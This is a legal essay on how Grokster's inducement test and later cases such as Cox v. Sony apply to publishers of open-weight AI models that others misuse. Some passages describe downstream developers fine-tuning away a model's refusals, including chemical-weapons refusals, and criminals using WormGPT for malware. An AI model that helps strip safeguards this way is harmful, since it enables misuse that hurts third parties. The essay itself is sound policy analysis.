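# Grokster's inducement test and the liability of open-weight AI model publishers for misuse by others

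## Open-weight models and liability for what other people do

An open-weight model is an artificial-intelligence model that anyone can download, run and alter on their own computers. Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot have all released models this way. Once a model is released, its users decide what to do with it. Some build medical tools, and others write phishing emails or generate pictures of a film studio's characters. US law has long had rules on when a company is liable for a wrong that someone else commits with its product. One of the best known comes from *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a Supreme Court case about two companies that gave away file-sharing software and could not see which files their users copied. A company that publishes an open-weight model is in a similar position, but it is unsettled whether the same rule applies to it.

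### What a publisher hands over

A model uses a very long series of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explains in its 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that during training, the developer runs the model on a great many examples and the weights are adjusted until the outputs meet the developer's objective. The weights contain the model's abilities and many of its refusals, but not as a list of rules that someone could open the file and read.

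*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) calls a model "an inert artifact", which becomes useful only when someone with technical skill and enough computing power runs it inside other software. But anyone with the weights, the software and the computer needs nothing more from the company that trained the model.

The publisher of an open-weight model is the company or group that first releases the weights. It posts them online and may add code and a description of the model, but it often keeps the training data to itself. "Open-weight" is therefore a more exact label than "open-source". Lee and colleagues note that many models called open-source come with the parameters but no information about the training data. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that each component of an AI system, from data and code to weights and operating records,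 has its own degree of openness, and that policymakers are wrong to treat the whole system as either open or closed. The weights matter most for liability because whoever holds them can use and change the model without asking the publisher.

Open-weight models usually come with a licence. The law firm Reed Smith says common licences, such as MIT, Apache 2.0 and the modified MIT licence that Moonshot uses for its Kimi models, typically disclaim all responsibility. Other licences forbid particular uses, though NTIA warns that publishers can find such terms hard to enforce. Either kind of licence is an agreement between the publisher and the person who downloads the model, so a film studio that never agreed to it can still sue.

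### What a publisher gives up

A company that runs a hosted service keeps the weights on its own machines. Customers send prompts through a web page or an API (a channel through which one program calls another) and receive only the answers. The company can therefore screen prompts and answers, change its filters for all customers at once, and close the account of someone who keeps asking for unlawful material. Reed Smith counts central filtering among the reasons closed models usually carry less copyright risk for the businesses that use them. Many closed providers also promise to cover customers who are sued over an output, typically on condition that they use the provider's built-in filters.

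A publisher of open weights can't see how people use the model, because they run it on their own or rented computers and don't have to send anything back. Hospitals and banks value this because they can keep confidential records in-house, but it also hides misuse from the publisher.

The publisher also loses the power to update a model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and other measures meant to stop the model from producing harmful or unlawful output. The publisher can post a better version, but nobody has to download it, and the old one still works.

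The publisher also cannot recall copies. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, can take a file down, but people who already have the file can pass it on by other means. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. These limits on publishers' control have already complicated attempts at regulation. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required monitoring and control of models after release. Nobel and colleagues write that publishers of the most advanced open-weight models could not have complied.

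The contrast with hosted services has limits. Users of closed models also get round safeguards, by wording their prompts cleverly or by modifying the model through an API where the company allows it, although NTIA finds that open-weight models have significantly fewer model-based safeguards overall. The largest and most heavily used models are also more likely to run in commercial data centres, where someone with a legal complaint has an identifiable business to contact, unlike with a small model on a laptop.

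The publisher still controls whether to release the model and what it does beforehand. It can give the weights to vetted researchers first, release parts of the system in stages and watch for problems, or test what others might do with the model. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that malicious parties could increase the harmful capabilities of its open-weight models. It therefore modified copies of the larger model as an attacker might, to find out whether the model could reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It did not release those copies. OpenAI also ran biology tests on competing open-weight models, and on most of the tests at least one competitor scored at or near the level of OpenAI's own model. A publisher that has done such work can hardly claim that it didn't expect others to modify its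 model, but in copyright law foresight alone does not create liability.

### Fine-tuning and the chain of hands

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data to change what it does. The process resembles the original training on a smaller scale. Someone collects examples of the output they want, and a program repeatedly measures how far the model's output is from those examples and adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. Because the weights already contain the model's general learning, fine-tuning typically takes far less money, skill and computing power than building a model from scratch.

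Fine-tuning can be useful or harmful. A developer can train a model on text in a language that its original training neglected, or train away its refusals. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a company that trains its model to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a later developer who overrides that training. Reed Smith warns businesses that they may also lose a model's copyright filters accidentally by fine-tuning it.

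Fine-tuning is one of several ways to alter a model. Quantization stores the weights as less precise numbers, pruning removes some of the weights, and merging combines several models into one. These last three methods don't require new data.

A downstream developer is someone other than the publisher who modifies a released model and may pass the result on. Williams and colleagues describe a large and growing population of these developers around the world, from individuals to big corporations. They explain that publishers want downstream developers because no single company has the staff or specialist knowledge to adapt a model to every trade. A hospital supplier can adapt a model for medical work, but somebody else can use the same freedom to remove its safeguards.

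Lee and colleagues call the whole sequence the generative-AI supply chain and divide it into eight stages, which is legally useful because it shows who made which choice. People create works, and others convert those works into data and compile the data into training sets. A developer trains a base model, and somebody, perhaps a different company, fine-tunes it. Somebody then deploys it in a usable service, and a user generates an output with it. In the eighth stage, alignment, people adjust the model and the surrounding system to meet people's needs, including safety and legal compliance. Alignment can happen both before and after deployment.

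Suppose a publisher releases an image model. A hobbyist fine-tunes it on a few hundred stills from an animated film until it draws the main character reliably, then uploads the new version to a hosting site. A shopkeeper downloads it, uses it to generate a picture of the character and sells T-shirts printed with the picture. The studio that owns the character notices the T-shirts. Four parties were involved in producing them: the publisher, the downstream developer (the hobbyist), the hosting site and the user (the shopkeeper). The publisher had no part in the fine-tuning, hosting or use, and may never hear of them.

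### Direct and secondary liability

A person who copies, adapts or distributes a copyrighted work without permission or a legal excuse is liable for direct infringement. Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that another person commits.

The operator of a hosted AI service is in roughly the position of a copy shop owner, and the publisher of an open-weight model is in roughly the position of the photocopier's manufacturer. If a student photocopies an entire textbook on the shop's self-service machine without a legal excuse, the student infringes directly. If the owner has put up a sign reading "Why buy the book?", the owner has encouraged the copying, which is contributory infringement. Even without a sign, the owner may be vicariously liable if they profited directly from the illegal copying and had the right and ability to stop it. The manufacturer is further removed from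 the copying because it sold the machine years ago, does not know who uses it and cannot switch it off.

Both forms of secondary liability depend on a direct infringement. If the student had permission to copy the book, neither the owner nor the manufacturer is liable. Copyright holders still often prefer to sue someone other than the direct infringer. In his opinion for the Court in *Grokster*, Justice Souter accepted that when very many people infringe with the same product, suing all of them may be impossible, and the only practical option may be to sue the distributor.

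### A body of law that judges made

Judges, rather than Congress, developed these rules for copyright. Justice Stevens wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984) that the Copyright Act "does not expressly render anyone liable for infringement committed by another." Courts had imposed such liability long before. The Kalem Company had made an unauthorised film of the novel *Ben Hur*, sold it to distributors and advertised it for showing in theatres. In 1911 the Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Holmes, held the company liable for the showings "on principles recognized in every part of the law".

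Copyright's rules on secondary liability take much of their structure from patent law. In 1952, Congress put two provisions on secondary liability into the Patent Act. One applies to anyone who "actively induces infringement of a patent". The other applies to anyone who sells a component knowing that it is specially made for infringement, but exempts a "staple article", an ordinary product with substantial lawful uses. The Supreme Court borrowed the staple-article exemption for copyright in *Sony* and the inducement rule in *Grokster*. Crouch (2026), in *Knowledge Isn't Enough*, reads the Court's latest decision, *Cox v. Sony Music*, as continuing this borrowing and leaving only two routes to contributory copyright infringement, one for each patent provision.

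The law professor Tyler Ochoa, in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, objects that the Court has confined secondary liability in copyright to categories borrowed from a different statute, although Congress in 1976 expected judges to keep developing the common law. He has some evidence for this. The 1976 Act gives copyright owners the exclusive right "to authorize" certain uses of their works, and the committee report on the bill explained that Congress chose those words to remove doubt about the liability of contributory infringers. His historical argument is serious, but seven justices joined the majority opinion in *Cox*, and lower courts must follow it.

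The Supreme Court's three main decisions on the subject are these:

- On 17 January 1984, in *Sony v. Universal*, the Court held that selling home video recorders was not contributory infringement, because the machines were capable of substantial noninfringing uses.
- On 27 June 2005, in *MGM v. Grokster*, it held that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright", and shows that object by clear expression or other affirmative steps, is liable for the infringements that users then commit.
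- On 25 March 2026, according to the summary in SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, it held that an internet provider was not contributorily liable for its subscribers' infringement, because it had neither induced that infringement nor provided a service tailored to it.

None of the three cases involved AI. Under their reasoning, a copyright owner who sues over an open release would gain little by proving that the publisher knew some people would misuse the model, because knowledge alone is not enough for liability. Most general-purpose models also have many lawful uses, so it is hard to call them tailored to infringement. A contributory infringement claim against the publisher of such a model will therefore usually depend on what the publisher intended.

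Open weights also raise concerns beyond copyright. Nobel and colleagues describe how criminals use WormGPT, a tool built on the open GPT-J model, to write malware and phishing emails. Williams and colleagues list intimate-image abuse, cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks of AI models that others can adapt. Victims of such misuse may have no copyright to assert, and *Grokster* is a copyright decision, even if Holmes traced the idea behind it to principles found throughout the law. There are therefore two questions: when the publisher of an open-weight model induces infringement, and whether the inducement rule applies to any other harm.

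## Distribution, knowledge and control: from Sony to Cox

A copyright owner who sues the publisher of an open-weight model can usually prove without much trouble that the publisher distributed the model, knew that some people would infringe with it, and did nothing to stop them afterwards. Since 1984 the Supreme Court has refused to hold a distributor liable for contributory infringement on facts like these alone. But its reasons have changed, and so has how much they protect distributors.

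### The Betamax

Most buyers of the Betamax, Sony's home video recorder, used it for time-shifting, which means taping a television programme to watch later. Universal and Disney argued that these buyers were infringing their copyrights and that Sony was liable for supplying the machine. Sony won at trial, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed because it thought the Betamax had no substantial noninfringing use.

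Sony nearly lost in the Supreme Court as well. Ochoa, relying on work by the law professor Jessica Litman, recounts that the justices first voted 5–4 against the company and that Justice Blackmun began writing the majority opinion. Justice O'Connor could not agree with it. The Court reheard the case in October 1983, and by January 1984 O'Connor had changed sides, giving Justice Stevens a 5–4 majority for Sony. The United States had about 800,000 video recorders at the time of the trial, and Americans had bought about 10 million by the time the case reached the Supreme Court.

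Stevens found two lawful uses for video recorders. The first was recording programmes whose copyright owners were happy to allow it. Representatives of the four major sports leagues testified that they had no objection, and the children's television host Fred Rogers approved of parents recording his show to watch with their children when everyone was at home. The second was time-shifting, or recording a programme to watch later, even when the copyright owner objected. Stevens held that this was fair use, a legal excuse for some unauthorised copying.

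In Sony, Justice Stevens drew on the staple-article exemption in section 271(c) of the patent statute to decide whether Sony was liable for selling video recorders that had noninfringing uses. The exemption protects sellers of goods "suitable for substantial noninfringing use", so that patent owners cannot control the trade in ordinary products that their patents don't cover. By the same reasoning, Universal's copyrights in its films did not entitle it to decide whether the public could buy video recorders.

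Stevens was less careful with the wording. As Ochoa points out, he stated the test in three different ways in three consecutive sentences, and none of them matches the patent statute. He wrote first that a seller is safe if the product is "widely used for legitimate, unobjectionable purposes", then that the product "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses", and then that the question was whether the Betamax was "capable of commercially significant noninfringing uses". The difference matters for a newly released model, which isn't yet widely used for anything but may be capable of substantial noninfringing uses. When the Court restated the rule in *Cox*, it kept "substantial" and "commercially significant" as alternatives and left out "widely used", which helps the publisher of a new model.

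### What *Grokster* made of *Sony*

By 2004 the Ninth Circuit had turned this rule into something close to immunity. It held that the distributor of a product with substantial lawful uses was liable only if it knew of specific infringements while contributing to them and failed to act. People could use Grokster's and StreamCast's software to share public-domain books and music that bands gave away. The court ruled for the companies because the software had such uses and because, without a central server, they never knew what a particular user was copying at the time.

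In *Grokster*, all nine justices thought the Ninth Circuit had misread *Sony*. Justice Souter wrote the Court's opinion, and the two concurrences conflict with each other. Souter explained that under *Sony*, courts can't presume that a distributor intended infringement merely because of how it designed or distributed a product with substantial lawful uses, but they can consider other evidence of intent.

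Suppose an image model can draw both landscapes and a film studio's characters. A court cannot infer from these abilities and the model's release alone that the publisher wanted people to make infringing pictures. It can consider the publisher's advertisements if they invite people to make such pictures. The court can presume intent from the product itself only if the product has no use except infringement.

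Souter also wrote that knowledge of infringement, even actual infringement, would not be enough for inducement, and nor would ordinary product support such as technical help and updates. In a footnote he added that if a product had substantial lawful uses, its distributor could not be liable for failing to take steps against infringement without other evidence of intent. He did count the defendants' failure to develop filters against them, but only because there was already plenty of evidence of their purpose.

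### How much lawful use is enough

The film and music companies had asked for a stricter rule, under which *Sony* would not protect a product used "principally" for infringement. Their statistician had searched one of the file-sharing networks and found that nearly 90% of the files available on it were copyrighted. Souter deferred the question because the case could go forward on inducement anyway. Six other justices did answer it, splitting three to three.

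Justice Ginsburg, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Kennedy, thought the companies had not shown enough lawful use to win without a trial. Much of their evidence came from declarations by people who liked file-sharing in principle. The film archivist Richard Prelinger, for example, declared that he welcomed the sharing of his films through Grokster, but later testified that he had no understanding of what Grokster was. Ginsburg accepted that the number of lawful copies might be large, but said it could still be tiny compared with the billions of files that people shared each month. She also complained that the lower courts had confused the uses of these two programs with those of peer-to-peer technology in general.

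Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Stevens and O'Connor, thought Grokster passed *Sony*'s test. The statistician had classed 75% of the files as infringing and another 15% as likely infringing, which left about 10%. Breyer noted that in *Sony* only about 9% of recordings were of programmes whose owners had said they didn't object. Ginsburg replied that the statistician had lacked the information to classify the last 10% of files and had not found them lawful. She added that the studios in *Sony* had owned well under 10% of the programmes on television, whereas the plaintiffs in *Grokster* owned or controlled most of the files in the survey.

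Breyer's larger point was that the word "capable" covers future uses as well as present ones. He conceded that 10% might be too little if it were never going to grow, but he expected lawful file-sharing to spread, and he thought the law should protect products whose good uses are still developing. He also worried about asking judges to predict markets or settle technical disputes. In *Grokster*, the studios said that filtering out infringing files was easy, the defendants said it was hard, and several apparently disinterested computer scientists agreed with the defendants. An inventor who guessed wrong about how a court would rule on such questions could face damages of up to $30,000 for each infringed work.

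The remaining three justices, Souter, Scalia and Thomas, joined neither concurrence, and the Court has never settled what percentage of noninfringing use is enough. This hardly matters for a general-purpose language model. People use such models to write software, translate letters and summarise their own documents, and a publisher could prove this even to Ginsburg's satisfaction. The disagreement could matter for a narrower model, such as one that mostly imitates the voices of famous singers. If Ginsburg was right that courts must look at the particular product, its publisher could not rely on the beneficial uses of other AI models.

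The statistician in *Grokster* could search the network and see what was on offer. Nobody can run a similar search on models inside private computers, so neither side is likely to have a figure like 90%. That lack of evidence would help the publisher under Breyer's approach but might not under Ginsburg's.

### The internet provider that kept serving infringers

*Cox* concerned how far a company could go in doing business with people it had reason to think were infringing. Cox Communications provides internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Sony Music and other record companies used the firm MarkMonitor to trace people sharing their music online, and over roughly two years MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. Each notice identified an account but could not show which person in a household or coffee shop had used the connection.

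Cox handled the notices by first sending warnings, then suspending the account until the subscriber responded. After 13 notices, the subscriber could lose the service. Cox terminated 32 subscribers for infringement during the period and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The record companies also pointed to statements in which employees complained about the notices and showed more interest in keeping the revenue. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement that MarkMonitor identified.

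The jury found Cox liable for wilful infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or a little under $100,000 a work. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit rejected the finding of vicarious liability, so it vacated the award. But it upheld the finding of contributory infringement, reasoning that supplying a product to someone you know will use it to infringe is culpable enough. A jury was already due to reassess the damages, so the question for the Supreme Court was whether Cox was liable at all.

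The Supreme Court held that Cox was not liable. Justice Thomas's majority opinion requires proof that the provider intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove this only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Cox had not encouraged anyone to infringe, and it had discouraged infringement with warnings and suspensions. Internet access also has many lawful uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* describes the result as a ruling on the evidence, in which proof that Cox kept serving accounts after repeated warnings was legally insufficient to show intent.

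Thomas gave few reasons for stopping at two routes. He wrote that Congress usually creates secondary liability expressly, and that because the Copyright Act does not, the Court was reluctant to go beyond what its cases had already recognised. He cited Ginsburg's concurrence in *Grokster* for the second route. Ochoa notes that she never used the word "tailored" or suggested that there were only two routes.

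Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with almost all of the majority's reasoning. She wrote that *Grokster* had read *Sony* as leaving room for other common-law rules of fault, and that the majority had now ruled them out without explaining why. She would have asked whether Cox aided and abetted the infringement, meaning that it took part with the intent of helping it succeed. Under that test, knowledge can sometimes prove intent. Someone who hands a gun to a person he is certain will shoot somebody may be treated as intending the shooting, whatever he hoped would happen.

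Sotomayor's most telling example is a customer who tells a new internet provider that his last one cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the new provider can sign him up without any risk of contributory liability. Sotomayor thought this defeated the purpose of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), which protects internet companies from copyright claims if, among other things, they have a policy of terminating repeat infringers. Companies that face no liability don't need that protection. Thomas replied that the Act only creates defences and expressly preserves a company's right to argue that its conduct was lawful in the first place.

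Cox won even on Sotomayor's approach because it didn't know who was infringing. She likened Cox, which sold service to smaller internet companies, to a gun manufacturer that sells to distributors, who then supply both honest and dishonest dealers. A publisher of open weights is even further removed from the people who misuse its product. It often doesn't know who has downloaded the model, and it cannot see what a downstream developer does with it or who uses the result. So a publisher would have a good chance of avoiding liability on Sotomayor's approach, unless a particular customer had told it what he was planning. Under the majority's rule, even that knowledge would not be enough to make the publisher liable.

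### The end of material contribution, and what a notice still does

For more than fifty years, lower courts had used a different test. In *Gershwin* (1971), the Second Circuit held that someone who knows of an infringement and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it is liable. The Ninth Circuit later adapted this test for computer systems, holding an operator liable if it knew that specific infringing material was available on its system and could take simple measures to prevent further damage, but didn't. Copyright owners could therefore supply the knowledge needed for liability by sending a notice.

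Thomas's opinion never discusses *Gershwin*, but material contribution seems unlikely to survive a holding that there are "only" two ways to prove intent. On 6 April 2026 the Court vacated a Fifth Circuit decision against another internet provider, Grande, and told the lower court to reconsider it in light of *Cox*. Defendants have been quick to rely on *Cox*. In a June motion to dismiss, X Corp. (2026) argued that *Cox* had rejected the material-contribution theory on which the plaintiffs had originally sued it.

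The older test had serious defenders. Marquette University law professor Boyden supported the record companies in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Prof. Bruce E. Boyden in Support of Respondents* (2025), urging the Court to look to the tort law of aiding and abetting, as Sotomayor did. Bloomberg Law's opinion article *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (2026) makes the fair point that appellate judges should explain a rule and anticipate its consequences, and that a simple rule may prove complicated in practice.

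On 31 March 2026, six days after the *Cox* decision, a federal judge in California ruled in *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*. Grecco's company said it had sent Twitter takedown notices for 111 works in photographs posted by users, and that Twitter had ignored them. The judge refused to dismiss the claims. She applied the old material-contribution test and found that removing the photographs would have been a simple measure. In a footnote, she distinguished *Cox* because Twitter had received detailed notices and done nothing. She rejected the inducement theory because failing to remove something doesn't show a wish to promote it.

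Goldman (2026), in *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, suspects that the judge had written most of the ruling before *Cox* came out and did not want to start again. He is right that the footnote is weak. Cox had received far more notices than Twitter, and the Supreme Court's decision did not depend on how detailed the notices were. A better distinction might be that Twitter was still displaying the photographs, whereas Cox only supplied connections, but the judge did not draw it explicitly.

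The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) takes the ruling more seriously, as a sign that *Cox* does not protect a company that is wilfully blind to specific infringements. In the patent case *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that inducing infringement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe, and that wilful blindness can substitute for that knowledge. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Being reckless or careless about the risk is not enough.

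But this doesn't help a plaintiff as much as Frankfurt Kurnit suggests. Wilful blindness substitutes for knowledge, and under *Cox* even actual knowledge is not enough. In an inducement case, *Global-Tech* may stop a defendant from pleading ignorance, but the plaintiff still has to prove that the defendant encouraged infringement.

A notice can still matter in other ways. A site that hosts other people's files generally has to act on notices to keep its protection under the DMCA, so a site hosting a fine-tuned model has good reason to read them. The judge in *Grecco* also held that ignoring a notice could make Twitter a direct infringer, and direct infringement requires no intent. Goldman thinks this is wrong, and another California court rejected a similar argument against YouTube in June 2026. The theory would apply to the publisher of a base model only if the weights on its own download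 page were themselves infringing copies, which is a separate question.

### Vicarious liability and the power to stop people

A defendant can be vicariously liable if it profits from an infringement and has the power to stop it, even without knowledge or intent. The Court did not rule on vicarious liability in *Cox*. Ochoa expects copyright owners to rely on it more now that contributory infringement is harder to prove.

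*A&M Records v. Napster* (2001) shows that a service can have enough control over infringement to face liability without hosting the infringing files. Napster's users kept their music on their own computers and sent it directly to each other, but Napster ran the central index they used to find it. Napster could search the index for infringing recordings and ban the users who shared them. The Ninth Circuit held that the record companies were likely to succeed on both contributory and vicarious liability. Napster shut down when it could not comply with the resulting injunction.

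Grokster and StreamCast had no such index, so the Ninth Circuit rejected the vicarious claim against them. It found that they did not monitor or control how people used the software and had no agreed right or current ability to supervise that use. The Supreme Court reversed on inducement grounds without disturbing that reasoning.

An open-weight publisher is much closer to Grokster than to Napster on this point. It has no index to search and no accounts to close. Its licence may give it a right to forbid infringing uses, but it cannot stop someone who is using the model offline. In *Napster*, the Ninth Circuit required the company to police its system only as far as the system's design allowed.

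The plaintiff must also prove a direct financial benefit. In *Cox*, the Fourth Circuit found none, because subscribers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed. A publisher that gives its weights away gets no fee, although a plaintiff might argue that the free model attracts customers to the publisher's paid services. The plaintiff would have a stronger claim over the paid service itself. If the publisher also runs the model for customers on its own servers, it can screen their prompts and close their accounts, and it may be vicariously liable for what they do there.

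### Does a continuing relationship remove the protection?

Before *Cox*, one could reasonably argue that *Sony* protected only companies whose relationship with customers ended at the sale. Sony's only contact with Betamax owners had come at that moment. On this view, *Sony* should not protect a business that updates its product, watches how people use it and can cut them off. In April 2025 Judge Stein relied on this difference in letting the *New York Times* pursue a contributory claim against OpenAI and Microsoft, which have an ongoing relationship with their users. The distinction would favor open-weight publishers, since most have no such relationship.

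The argument is hard to reconcile with *Cox*. The company billed its subscribers every month, knew which accounts had drawn notices and could disconnect them. It readily disconnected people who didn't pay. If a continuing relationship were enough to remove the protection, Cox should have lost. Thomas nonetheless applied the reasoning of *Sony* to a service, and Ochoa describes the holding as essentially the *Sony* rule with "service" in place of "product".

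Ochoa thinks the majority should have taken the difference more seriously. A manufacturer can only guess which buyers will infringe, whereas a provider may learn that a particular customer is infringing and must then decide whether to keep serving them. The criticism is reasonable, but the majority did not adopt this position. The distinction still matters for vicarious liability, where a plaintiff must prove, among other things, that the defendant had the power to stop the customer.

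So a publisher doesn't risk contributory liability merely by staying in contact with the people who use its model. It can release a corrected version, answer technical questions and run a forum for developers. In *Grokster*, the Court had already treated updates and technical support as innocent in themselves. But the publisher may be at risk if its staff use the forum to explain how to copy a particular studio's characters.

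### Giving up control on purpose

A publisher of open weights cannot stop users from misusing its model because it chose to release the weights instead of keeping them on its own servers. It seems strange that this choice should improve its legal position. A company that hosts its model and tries to screen out infringement keeps the kind of control that can make it vicariously liable, while a company that releases the same model does not. According to Ochoa, Grokster and StreamCast made a similar choice, operating without a central index because they wanted to avoid being held liable as Napster was.

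As the law stands, giving up control does not by itself count against a distributor. Every manufacturer that sells a product outright gives up control of it, as Sony did with every Betamax. Treating the release of weights as proof of a bad purpose would mean inferring intent from the way a company distributes a product, which Souter said *Sony* forbids. Release does not fit the definition of wilful blindness very well either. *Global-Tech* requires deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth, whereas a publisher usually loses sight of its users as a side effect of letting them run the model privately.

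The reasons for a release can still be relevant evidence. Two companies might publish similar image models, the first because it wants hospitals and small businesses to be able to run the model in-house. At the second, managers write to each other that customers are clamouring for cartoon characters, and that once the weights are out the studios will have nobody to complain to. A court should be able to use those messages as evidence against the second company. The wish to avoid complaints would prove little alone, because a company can dislike lawsuits without wanting anybody to infringe. Combined with the remark about customer demand, it looks much more like a plan to profit from infringement.

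This is probably the right place for copyright law to draw the line. If courts penalised publishers simply for giving up control, they would have to decide for every release whether the publisher should have used a hosted service, a staged release or a better filter. Breyer's doubts about judges' ability to settle such questions apply with some force to AI. The drawback is that copyright law gives publishers little reason to keep any control. Legislators could change that by imposing duties before release, when publishers have the most control.

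### The position of a general-purpose base model

In the earlier example, a shopkeeper sells T-shirts with a picture of a film character, made with a hobbyist's fine-tuned version of an image model. If the studio sued the publisher of the original model, it could not seriously claim that the model is tailored to infringement, because the model can draw nearly anything. It might have a stronger claim over a more specific component. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, a court looked separately at scripts that allegedly served only to fetch and prepare a dataset containing pirated books, even though they came inside a general toolkit. A court could likewise look separately at an add-on for drawing this one character, even if the publisher bundled it with the model.

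Suppose the studio then sends the publisher a notice about the T-shirts, and the publisher leaves the model on its website. The studio could prove that the publisher knew about the infringement and did nothing, but that was not enough against Cox after 163,148 notices. *Grecco* offers the studio some hope, but Twitter was displaying the photographs named in the notices and could have taken them down. The publisher can't do the same because it has neither the hobbyist's version of the model nor the shopkeeper's picture. If it tested the model before release and found that people could fine-tune it to copy characters, the results would still prove only that it knew this could happen.

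A vicarious liability claim would fail because the publisher had no control over the shopkeeper's use of the model, unless the shopkeeper made the picture on the publisher's hosted service. The studio's remaining argument would be that the publisher released the model to get people to make pictures like this one. To prove that, the studio would need evidence of what the publisher said and did.

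## Purpose: what Grokster requires and what proves it

To prove inducement under *Grokster*, a copyright owner has to show that the defendant distributed something people can use to infringe, and that recipients did infringe with it. The defendant's purpose must also have been to promote that use, as shown by "clear expression or other affirmative steps". Posting a model's weights online is plainly distribution. With most open-weight models, the hard part will be proving purpose.

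Courts count these elements differently. In *Columbia Pictures Industries v. Fung* (2013), the Ninth Circuit listed distribution, infringement, an object of promoting infringement, and causation. The defendant, Gary Fung, whose website isoHunt helped people find films to download, argued that affirmative steps were a requirement separate from the improper object. The court disagreed. It read "affirmative steps" as describing how a plaintiff must prove the object, and it said that *Grokster* requires "a high degree of proof". In New York, Judge Kimba Wood applied a two-part test to the file-sharing program LimeWire. According to Skadden's *Arista Records v. Lime Group Summary* (2010), she asked whether the company had engaged in purposeful conduct that encouraged infringement, and whether it had intended to encourage it. A plaintiff needs much the same evidence under either version.

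Fung also pointed out that he had distributed no "device", since other people had written the downloading software. The Ninth Circuit held that the rule also covers services. Its example was a copy shop that advertises its willingness to copy protected works, which can be liable even if it uses someone else's machine. So a company that fine-tunes models to order, or runs a website collecting them, can't escape the rule by arguing that it never published a model of its own.

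### What Grokster and StreamCast did

Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let people copy files directly from each other's computers. StreamCast's was called Morpheus. A search request passed from one user's machine to the next until it reached one that had the file, and no central server handled the request or the transfer. According to Souter's opinion, people had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software.

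Grokster and StreamCast, like the publisher of an open-weight model, could not see what people did with their software. The Supreme Court looked at how the companies had behaved towards the infringement they couldn't see, and their inability to see it did not decide the case either way. They knew about the infringement in general. They conceded that most downloads were infringing, and the studios had notified them of 8 million copyrighted files that people could obtain with the software.

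StreamCast built its business around Napster's legal troubles. While the record companies were suing Napster, StreamCast gave away a Napster-compatible program to collect the email addresses of Napster's users and promote Morpheus to them. One executive wrote that if a court shut Napster down, StreamCast would be ready to "capture the flood of their 32 million users". One of its advertisements asked, "When the lights went off at Napster ... where did the users go?" The chief technology officer said that the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because that was the best way to get into the news.

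The evidence against Grokster was thinner. Its name apparently came from Napster's, and the company put codes in its website so that people searching for "Napster" would find Grokster. It also sent a newsletter linking to articles about the popular copyrighted music its software could access.

Both companies answered emails from users who wanted help playing copyrighted films they had downloaded. Grokster's founder said he often hadn't read these emails fully. Neither company tried to filter out copyrighted files. StreamCast turned down another company's offer to help monitor infringement and blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring its network.

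### How the Supreme Court weighed the evidence

Souter found three features of this evidence particularly notable. The companies had aimed at Napster's former users, a known source of demand for infringement. They had not tried to develop filters. They earned their money by showing users advertisements, so their income grew with use of the software, and that use was overwhelmingly infringing.

He wrote that the advertising income alone would not have justified an inference of unlawful intent. Under footnote 12, missing filters alone are not enough either if the product is capable of substantial noninfringing uses, because holding otherwise "would tread too close to the *Sony* safe harbor". He put no similar limit on the evidence that the companies had courted Napster's users.

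Under footnote 12, a court may give weight to a missing filter only when it has other evidence of what the publisher wanted. The footnote is probably the most important sentence in the opinion for publishers of open weights, because they cannot filter what people do with a model after release. If a missing or ineffective filter were enough to prove a bad purpose, many of these publishers would have reason to worry.

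The record didn't show whether StreamCast had ever released some of its promotional material. Souter thought this made no difference on the facts of the case, because an inducing message matters mainly as proof, in the defendant's own words, of an unlawful purpose. Proving that a company sent such a message to the public is the "preeminent but not exclusive" way of showing that it took active steps towards infringement.

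Souter called the unlawful objective "unmistakable", but the Court did not hold either company liable. The lower courts had granted the companies summary judgment, a ruling made without a trial when no important fact is genuinely in dispute. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling and sent the case back, telling the trial court to reconsider the studios' own request for summary judgment.

### The 2006 ruling against StreamCast

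Grokster settled soon afterwards, and by the summer of 2006 StreamCast was the only defendant left. The case returned to Judge Stephen Wilson in California, who had ruled for both companies in 2003. On 27 September 2006, in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (2006), he granted summary judgment against StreamCast, finding that no reasonable factfinder could conclude that it had not intended to induce infringement.

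Wilson began with the scale of the infringement. A statistician had designed a study that searched Morpheus for randomly chosen dictionary words. It found that about 87% of the files on offer and almost 97% of the files people requested were infringing or very likely to be. Wilson accepted that such figures do not prove intent by themselves, but he thought they made it more likely that StreamCast condoned the infringement.

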